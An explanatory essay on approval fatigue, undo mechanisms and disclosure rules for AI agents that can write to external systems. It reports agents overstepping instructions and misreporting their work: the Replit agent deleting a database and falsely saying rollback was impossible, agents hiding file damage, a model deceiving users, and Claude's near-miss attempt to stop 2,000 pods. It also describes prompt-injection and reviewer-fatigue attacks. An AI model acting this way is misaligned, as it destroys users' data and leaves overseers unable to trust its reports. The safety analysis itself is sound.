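Anthropic concluded that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such rules, and its data covers only its own models over a few months. The sample also included tests and simulated actions that Claude couldn't always tell from real ones. Rules that follow this advice could still require approval for particular actions, such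 as large payments.

### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users accepted 93% of the requests they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users do push back on some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

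Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers blocked six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

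Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

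*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller change in real work. The study followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from AI coding agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the first half of each reviewer's active period and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

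Between January and June 2025, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure code quality. The agents received updates during the period, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

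Interviews also suggest that approval can become a habit. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. If an assistant stopped asking after 20 quick approvals, it could be treating fatigue as standing permission.

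Attackers could exploit the habit too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. For example, an attacker might have an agent ask to open a dozen ordinary files before it asks to upload one.

### Watching, and asking less often

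Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with *dark patterns*, designs that steer visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. They watched a playback, letting it run if they approved and skipping if they disagreed. Supervision helped people avoid the dark patterns, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort. Operator's watch mode required much the same kind of supervision from its users.

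Asking at better moments may reduce the burden. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people dealing with an agent's mistakes. They usually checked the result, went back through the steps to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers used this pattern to calculate when a check would be worth the time it took. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo the 27 later steps. A check after step 10 would cut that to seven.

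In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checks at the calculated points to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.54% faster with the calculated checks. But the model is designed to save time and gives no extra weight to a step that can't be undone, so a developer would still need a separate rule for placing an order at step 4.

Frequent approval requests can annoy a user even when each one is reasonable. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a forum post, a ChatGPT user complains about having to approve every change to project records in Notion, a note-taking and planning app. The user always approves these changes, which are to fields such as status and time estimates, and asks for standing approval for them, with confirmation only for destructive actions. ChatGPT's permission levels for connected apps would meet part of this request.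 But overwriting the deadlines of 400 tasks could do as much damage as deleting a page, unless the user could get the old dates back.

In auto mode, the user no longer makes most of these decisions. Claude Code can read files and edit files in the current project without a check, partly because developers can review the edits later. A second model examines riskier actions, such as most shell commands, and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

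Anthropic tested an earlier version of the second model on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the Wilson interval for that rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

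### Ways to take an action back

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. Developers can also redesign the action in several ways to make it undoable.

| Method | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant writes a message and the user sends it | The user may send it without reading it |
| Delayed sending | The message waits for a while, and the user can cancel it | The user may not look until it has gone |
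| Spending cap | Software blocks payments above a set total | The user can still lose money below the cap |
| Soft deletion | Deleted items stay in a trash folder for a time | The folder may empty before anyone notices |
| Snapshot | The system saves a copy that the user can restore | Later work, and anything outside the copy, is lost |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first, such as cancelling a booking | Fees and other people's reactions may remain |

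A spending cap limits the loss when an action can't be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer the reversible version of an action when there is one. It also recommends the *dry run*, in which a system shows what a command would do without running it.

These methods let the user decide after the action, when they can see its results. Before the action, the user has to imagine what "tidy the archive" will do, whereas afterwards they can look at which files have moved. By then any mistake has already happened, so the undo has to work.

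### How GoEX pairs undo with a limit on damage

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes software designed around this idea. The software sits between a language model and the services the model acts on. It runs the model's action, lets the user inspect the result, and offers to reverse the action. When an action can't be reversed, the software relies on *damage confinement*, which limits what the model can reach.

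Its method of undoing depends on the system:

- **Online services.** GoEX looks in a table for the call that reverses the action, such as deleting a Slack message that the model has just posted. If the table has no entry, it asks the language model to write one and records whether the reversal worked. Developers who need guarantees can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to actions on it.
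- **Databases.** GoEX can hold a change open until the user decides to keep it or cancel it, which is reliable but slower and can make other users wait. It can also make the change at once and have the model write a reversal, which it first tests on a small imitation of the database.
- **Files.** GoEX can save versions with Git, a widely used system for tracking changes to files. It can also have the model write a reversal and test it on a copy of the folder.

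To limit damage, GoEX gives the model only the login details that the request seems to need. For a request to send a Slack message, it provides the user's Slack login but not their bank login. The prototype looks for the service's name in the request, so it might provide no login for "tell Priya I'm late," even if the user meant on Slack. Developers can replace this rule with a better one.

The paper opens with an assistant that emails sensitive information to the wrong person, which GoEX can't reverse. For email, it suggests letting the assistant read messages but not send them. That prevents the mistake, but the user can no longer send email through the assistant. Patil and colleagues present a design that shows how the two ideas fit together, but they don't measure how often the reversals written by the model succeed, so the paper doesn't show how well the design works.

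### What newer systems have measured

Many later designs borrow the *transaction* from databases. A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Banks use transactions so that money can't leave one account without reaching another.

An agent's steps often involve companies that don't share a database, so developers use compensating transactions, which offset completed steps, instead of a database rollback. If an agent books a flight and then finds that every hotel is full, the software can cancel the flight, but the airline may keep a fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions into those that the software can fully offset, partly offset or not offset at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that can undo agents' actions.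 SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, which a separate undo agent can work back through.

Other systems delay the actions they can't offset. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) has an agent make local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. This could catch a combination that looks harmless one step at a time, such as reading a medical letter and then writing to a stranger.

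Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system, Atomix, by deliberately causing faults while agents worked. Atomix recovered cleanly more often than the alternatives and added only microseconds to each tool call. It also stopped irreversible actions from taking effect too early, provided that the software had classified them correctly. But even the trained annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study of phone apps often disagreed about how reversible an action was. If a developer marks "create calendar event" as reversible, Atomix can delete the event later, but the guests may already have received their invitations.

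The most detailed test concerns files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes, but after each command YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine-looking commands that also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied a program's source code to another folder and deleted the original, and Claude Code took this to be part of the deployment.

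In those three tasks, YoloFS still held the changes for a user to reject. But the experiment used an automated driver instead of a person, so it doesn't show whether a user would have caught them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot there than in a list of 600 changes.

YoloFS also reduced how often Claude Code needed user input, from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task on 112 ordinary file tasks, while the success rate stayed about the same (98% without YoloFS and 99% with it). Codex also needed input only 0.4 times per task because it ran commands in its sandbox, so undo isn't the only way to reduce interruptions.

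YoloFS saves many of its questions for actions it can't undo. An agent can delete a file in the project without asking, because the deletion isn't final until the user accepts it. By default, it has to ask before reading files elsewhere in the user's home folder, which may contain passwords or private keys. An ordinary assistant could divide its actions the same way, for example by moving calendar events freely but asking before inviting anyone new.

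Few systems offer any of this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified included a way to roll back changes.

### Why the same deletion can be harmless or final

The same deletion can take a few seconds to undo or destroy a year of photographs, depending on what copies exist. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which held the app's real records, even though he had told it not to change anything. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

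The deletion turned out to be reversible because Replit had kept an earlier state of the database. Lemkin might still have lost the data if he had believed the agent. A recovery feature should therefore show users directly which copies exist, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account.

Anthropic described a near miss in August 2026. During a long internal session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If they had run, the loss would have depended largely on when each job had last saved its progress, because a job can resume from its last save but must start again if it has never saved.

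Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Some described weaknesses that hadn't yet done harm. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% concerned overwritten or otherwise altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the report included whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

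People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in seconds, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower than in these reports. Developers in the reports could usually restore work they had saved in Git, but not unsaved changes or personal files without a backup. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the command line reads that symbol as a shortcut to it.

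A backup also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it. Git normally keeps its history in a folder inside the project, so an agent that deletes the whole project deletes the history too. A reviewer who sees "the user can restore earlier versions" should check where those versions are stored and whether the assistant's permissions would let it remove them. Restoring a copy once as a test would also show whether the backup works.

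### What undo can't recover

Undo can reverse an agent's changes to a system, but it can't take back information that people have already learned from it. Leaking a file doesn't change the original, so restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse the leak.

Delivered messages have the same problem. If an assistant emails a supplier to cancel an order, a second email can reverse the cancellation only if the supplier hasn't already sold the goods to someone else. Delaying the first email is more useful, because the user can stop it before it leaves their account.

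Errors that nobody notices are the hardest to undo. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell, but people can't report damage they never discover. Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about an error. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%.

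Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find errors in finished work. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

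The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the hidden mistake than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference is the time it takes to fix something, but the successful attempts also included longer stretches without typing, when people may have been reading or thinking.

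An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. When a hidden mistake came right after a task in which the checks had failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 attempts. When they did one correct task in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When an agent does all its work before the user reviews it, the user may confidently approve a batch of changes without noticing an error, and the software may then delete the copies needed to reverse them. A developer could keep those copies for some time after approval. To decide how long, they could plant harmless errors in a trial, such as a calendar entry on the wrong day, and measure how long users take to notice.

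## What the rules require and what developers published

Users can't see how often an assistant fails to ask for approval, so customers and outside reviewers depend on the developer to measure this and publish the results. Several policies and laws require AI developers to document risks, but most of them concern new models and catastrophic harm. A developer can therefore let an assistant send email or spend money without triggering any of these requirements.

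Some of the required documents are public, like system cards. Others go only to a company's own safety staff or to a regulator, so they don't help someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

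The framework covers new frontier models and some changes to existing ones. These include any "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that means OpenAI's earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. The examples given are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding significant new features.

These reports assess whether a model could contribute to severe harm and whether the safeguards against it are good enough. Write access could be a significant new feature without changing those assessments. The reports would still apply if ChatGPT started sending calendar invitations, but might not if it started ordering laboratory supplies without supervision.

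These reports are also internal and go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that advises the company's leaders. OpenAI separately promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", but it can decide which deployments are major.

Operator's system card shows how the framework treats actions. OpenAI considered what browsing with a mouse and keyboard added to GPT-4o's risks, and adapted two tests whose results it could affect. One tested whether Operator could help with steps in making a biological agent. OpenAI found that Operator succeeded on 1% of the tasks. It reached a DNA supplier's upload page in all ten attempts, but in another task it always failed to copy the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus genome from the screen.

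The other test covered acquiring resources, such as money and computing power. Operator registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, but failed at most tasks that involved code or a terminal. OpenAI rated both risks as low.

Ordering DNA and renting a machine both require write access, so the framework does cover actions that could be steps towards a catastrophe. Operator's ordinary mistakes, such as the email to the wrong person, appear in a different part of the card. The ChatGPT agent card is divided the same way. OpenAI discussed missed confirmations under product-specific risks and reserved the framework's assessment for biological and other severe harms. If OpenAI had published only what the framework required, readers might never have learned the agent's confirmation recall.

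Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The changes in that article concern monitoring, security and earlier safeguards during development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI designed its new monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Neither article mentions a new rule on when to publish a system card.

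The existing framework still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A search found no published revision. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass between stages of development and release, but the review is internal.

### Anthropic's policy and three sets of public rules

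The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, redacted where necessary, on the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards address them. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis.

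Write access alone would not trigger an extra report. If new tools made a catastrophe more likely, the next regular report should take them into account, so the public might learn about them within a few months. But the policy is about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could comply without publishing how often Claude deletes the wrong calendar event.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

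Signatories to the code write a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They must update it if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of what could do this include giving the model additional tools and changing how it is integrated into other systems.

Of the five sets of rules here, the code comes closest to covering write access, but a change in access counts only if it matters for systemic risk. Letting thousands of agents run commands on company networks might qualify, but letting ChatGPT book meetings almost certainly wouldn't. When a change does qualify, signatories send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

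California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

The act doesn't define how much modification is substantial. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Connecting a model to Gmail doesn't modify the model in the ordinary sense. A developer could adopt a broader definition that includes new tools, but the act doesn't require it to.

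Customers might not find answers to their questions even in a new report under SB 53. Every developer must list facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines by incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers can include all of this in a system card, but they don't have to test whether the assistant asks before it pays. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the public doesn't see.

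New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. It requires a public report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, much as California's does, so the answer for write access is probably the same.

| Rule | What triggers a document | Who sees it | Does write access alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, or a change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Staff see the reports, and the public sees findings for major deployments | Only if it affects severe harm |
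| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A regular schedule, or a much more capable model | The public, with redactions | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A material change to the case for accepting systemic risks | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Possibly, if the change is large |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Probably not |
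| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public | Probably not |

The answers for California and New York are interpretations of the laws' wording, not court rulings. The definition of a frontier model depends on how much computing went into its training, and giving a model a browser and a payment card involves no training, although someone could argue that, for practical purposes, it modifies the model.

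### What OpenAI published at each launch

OpenAI has published more about its agents than these rules seem to require. The table lists its main launches that gave an assistant write access or extended that access.

| Date | Change | New model? | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI launches Operator | Yes | System card |
| 11 March 2025 | Developers get access to Operator's model | No | New section in the card |
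| 23 May 2025 | Operator moves to o3 | Yes | Addendum |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent | Yes | New system card |
| 17 October 2025 | Business customers can build connectors that write (beta) | No | None named in the release note |
| 3 December 2025 | ChatGPT can create issues in Jira | No | None named in the release note |
| 13 March 2026 | Google and Microsoft apps gain write actions | No | None named in the release note |
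| 27 March 2026 | Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps gain write actions | No | None named in the release note |
| 8 April 2026 | ChatGPT can send email from shared Outlook mailboxes | No | None named in the release note |
| 5 June 2026 | Users can send email from drafts in ChatGPT on the web | No | None named in the announcement |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work | Yes | GPT-5.6 system card |
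| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI launches dots | No | Test results, but no separate card found |
| 13 November 2026 | Dots can pay with ChatGPT Wallet | No | None found |

In this record, a new model always came with a card or an addendum. When OpenAI added write access to a product without changing the model, it usually announced the change in a release note or blog post. The main exception is the section it added to Operator's card in March 2025.

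The pattern is less clear for connected apps than it looks in the table. Even if a release note doesn't mention a safety document, OpenAI may have tested the apps internally or published a relevant result in one of its model cards.

### Operator's API section

On 11 March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers use Operator's model through its API under the name `computer-use-preview`. They could now build the model into their own products and have it control programs outside a browser.

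OpenAI added a section to the existing card that explained how this changed the risks:

- The model was more likely to make mistakes outside a browser. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and OpenAI recommended human oversight.
- Developers could change the system message, which might help them get the model to take actions that OpenAI didn't allow.
- A prompt injection could do more damage if the model was controlling someone's own computer.
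- Developers could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale.

OpenAI tested for missed confirmations. It also carried over Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites, expanded its monitoring for misuse, and gave developers a ready-made container, an isolated environment for running the agent.

This is the closest precedent for updating a card when an unchanged model becomes able to do more. The section is about a page long and lets readers see what changed without comparing two full cards. The precedent is imperfect because the launch also changed who controlled the model's instructions, whereas a new button in ChatGPT for sending email would leave OpenAI in control of them.

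OpenAI has continued to update its cards when it makes a model available in a new way. It published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day with more information about safeguards for the API.

In the card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it might later revisit three launch restrictions: watch mode, the limits on the terminal's network access, and its decision to turn off ChatGPT's memory. It had turned off memory so that a hidden instruction couldn't make the agent leak what ChatGPT remembered about the user. Relaxing any of these restrictions would have changed the risk without a new model or tool, and a reader of the original card might not have known about the change.

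### How ChatGPT's apps moved from reading to writing

ChatGPT's connections to other services began mostly as ways to find information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, the release notes for its plan for smaller organisations, shows how they changed. From August 2025, ChatGPT could search Outlook and Gmail for relevant messages during ordinary chats. A batch of connectors added in November, including those for the payments company Stripe and the brokerage Alpaca, also only fetched content.

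OpenAI gave ChatGPT write access in stages. In October 2025, business customers could start building their own MCP connectors that could write data as well as read it, for example to update customer records. In December, an Atlassian connector let ChatGPT create issues and start workflows in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work. OpenAI told customers that users would approve all these actions in the chat.

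The largest change came on 13 March 2026, when OpenAI added write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps. ChatGPT could draft emails in Outlook, create Google documents and spreadsheets, and set up meetings. OpenAI kept these actions off in Business workspaces until an administrator enabled them for each app. Some organisations that used Microsoft's apps also needed their Microsoft administrator to approve wider permission scopes.

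Two days earlier, OpenAI had widened the scopes for the Microsoft apps and said that this did not switch on any new actions. This order is sensible for security, because an administrator can consider the permissions and the actions separately.

The defaults soon became more permissive for some apps. On 25 March, OpenAI combined its apps for Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides into one Google Drive app and turned the new actions on by default for Business workspaces. OpenAI didn't list which of these actions could write data. People who had already connected the older apps had to reconnect to get the new actions, and a Google administrator might have to approve the scopes again.

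On 27 March, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox, adding write actions where the services supported them. OpenAI enabled the updated apps automatically, but administrators had to approve any wider scopes before the new write actions would work. Administrators could review the individual actions in their settings, and had to find and switch off any they didn't want.

On 8 April, OpenAI added the ability to send email from a shared Outlook mailbox, which a company might use for invoices or customer complaints. The user needs the right Microsoft permissions, and OpenAI advised administrators to review the controls before enabling the new actions. An email from a shared mailbox can do more harm than the same email from an employee's own account, because the recipient may take it as the company's official answer.

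On 5 June, OpenAI announced on X that people could send ChatGPT's email drafts directly from its web version, according to Digital Trends. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* found that it worked only with Gmail and Outlook and wasn't available on the Free or Go plans. The release notes for Business customers up to 18 June don't list the feature. When TechRadar asked Google's Gemini to send an email, it replied that it couldn't send messages directly.

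The release notes from March mostly link to OpenAI's help pages. These are useful for administrators because they explain how to limit what each app can do, but a system card should also describe how often those controls fail.

### The nearest published tests

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking on its website on 5 March, eight days before the Google and Microsoft apps gained write actions. The card for GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after that card.

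The GPT-5.5 card reports a test relevant to connected apps, in which OpenAI hid instructions in the results that connectors returned to see whether they made the model disobey its real instructions. The test used known attacks, so it can't show how the model would respond to a new kind.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 asked for confirmation, but only during computer use, when the model operates a screen with clicks and keystrokes. For connected apps, software can enforce confirmation. The computer-use test doesn't show whether that software works, and a poor result might not matter for connected apps if the software stops every sensitive call.

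Customers therefore can't learn from this test how often ChatGPT sends an Outlook message without the required approval. A test that measured this would use the real Outlook app at its default permission level, and count how many messages required approval and how many of those were sent without it.

OpenAI releases models often, so a system card that could cover a new feature usually comes out soon after the feature does. This supports OpenAI's current practice only if the next card tests the feature. A general test of prompt injection is little help in judging whether ChatGPT will invite the wrong client to a meeting.

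### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, which use its already released model GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton tested one. His dot drafted an email to a lawyer about a new company holiday policy and helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding a lease and checking budget documents.

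The launch came a day after OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI's executives reassured customers that dots would use the earlier model, which the company considered much better aligned. The risk also depends on what a dot can access. A search found no separate system card for dots, although OpenAI published the results of some tests, such as the simulated attacks by email.

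On 13 November, OpenAI gave dots a way to pay. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that hides the user's real card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The service was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. This is a much stronger check than the one that failed when Operator bought the eggs, because Wallet won't pay until the user has approved, whereas Operator's check relied on the model detecting that it was about to make a purchase.

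Wallet is also a clear example of a consequential feature released without a new model. OpenAI described its safeguards, but a search found no system card or addendum for it. It would help to know how often dots put the wrong item in the basket, and how often users notice before they approve. Eighteen days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex (*ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*) and published an addendum to the Astra card on the same day (*Safety*, OpenAI's list of its safety posts).

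More people can also get write access without any new actions being added. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and are now on by default for Enterprise customers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated wider availability as a risk in itself.

A shared account can have a similar effect. Since 29 September, a team owner in ChatGPT Enterprise has been able to enable one approved connection for the whole team, so members don't each have to connect their own account. The team can then set up a task that posts a weekly project update to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The posting tool may be the same as before, but it now runs on a schedule and under an account several people share.

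### A launch each from Anthropic and Google

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude click and type in a user's browser, to an initial 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic explained the risks in a blog post, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, instead of a dedicated system card.

The post contained results that a reviewer would look for in a card. Anthropic tested 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, a malicious email claimed the user needed to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking for confirmation. Anthropic used the pilot to find more attacks before it let more people use the extension.

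Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a model card on 7 October 2025. It was a new model, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that developers could build into their products to operate websites. Google added a safety check on each proposed action, and developers could require the user's confirmation before high-stakes actions.

These two launches don't establish a pattern for either company, but they show that a document's name is a poor guide to what it covers. Anthropic's post included a failure rate for the product people were about to use. A card for a new model can be much longer and still leave out the feature a customer cares about.

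### What the Elevated Risk label marks

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels to warn users about individual features. One of the first examples was internet access for Codex. A developer who turns it on can see what will change, what risks it may introduce and when it makes sense to use it. OpenAI also attaches the label to the "Allow all actions" permission level for connected apps.

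The label therefore marks the removal of a safeguard more clearly than it marks write access. At the usual permission level, a user can let ChatGPT make changes in Notion or send email with approval, and never choose the labelled setting. This may be reasonable, since approval reduces the risk, but people who see no label could conclude that OpenAI has found no serious risk in the feature.

The label mainly concerns prompt injection, so a user couldn't learn from it how likely an assistant is to misread an ordinary request, as Operator did with the eggs.

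OpenAI plans to remove a feature's risk label once it decides that security has improved enough. A missing label could then mean either that OpenAI never considered the feature risky or that it removed the label. The label also has no test score, so a reviewer can use it as a reason to look more closely at a feature but not to compare two products.

### How many agents have their own safety documents

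Few developers had published a safety document for a particular agent by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browsers and tools for businesses. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The researchers also found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no public information about outside testing for 23. Many of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their developers may be relying on the cards for those models, but a card for Claude can't show what happens when another company connects the model to a payroll system and decides which changes need approval.

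The index counts documents and disclosures, so it doesn't show which agents are safest. A company might test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a card with few useful results. The index's data also predates most of the write actions in ChatGPT's apps and the launch of OpenAI's dots. Two of the four cards were for OpenAI products, and OpenAI has since withdrawn one of those products, ChatGPT agent.

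## Should write access by itself require new documentation?

Requiring new documentation when an assistant first gains write access to a class of external system would cover launches that most existing rules leave out. The developer would have to publish a safety update by the launch, even if the model had not changed.

The rule depends on what counts as a class of system. One sensible way to divide systems is by what they hold, such as mail, calendars, files, work records or money. An assistant that could already read a calendar would need a documentation update when it first added an event, but not when it connected to a second calendar service. Browsers need their own class, because an assistant that can press buttons on any website can change almost every kind of system. Otherwise a developer could publish one update for a browser agent and never have to publish another.

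People would still disagree about where to draw the boundaries. For example, paying a shop through ChatGPT Wallet and confirming a share trade through a plugin both move money, but a user might want separate evidence about each.

### Similar proposals

None of the works below proposes this rule in these words, though several come close. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, suggests that developers use a stricter release process for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants. This distinction is similar, but it determines how carefully developers test and introduce a change, not what they publish.

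*Context Scaling* (2026) recommends disclosing material changes in an assistant's behaviour or its use of data to affected users, because stored memories and other lasting context can change what an assistant does after the model has passed its safety tests. A developer following this advice might need to disclose a change to a read-only assistant's memory, which the write-access rule would not cover.

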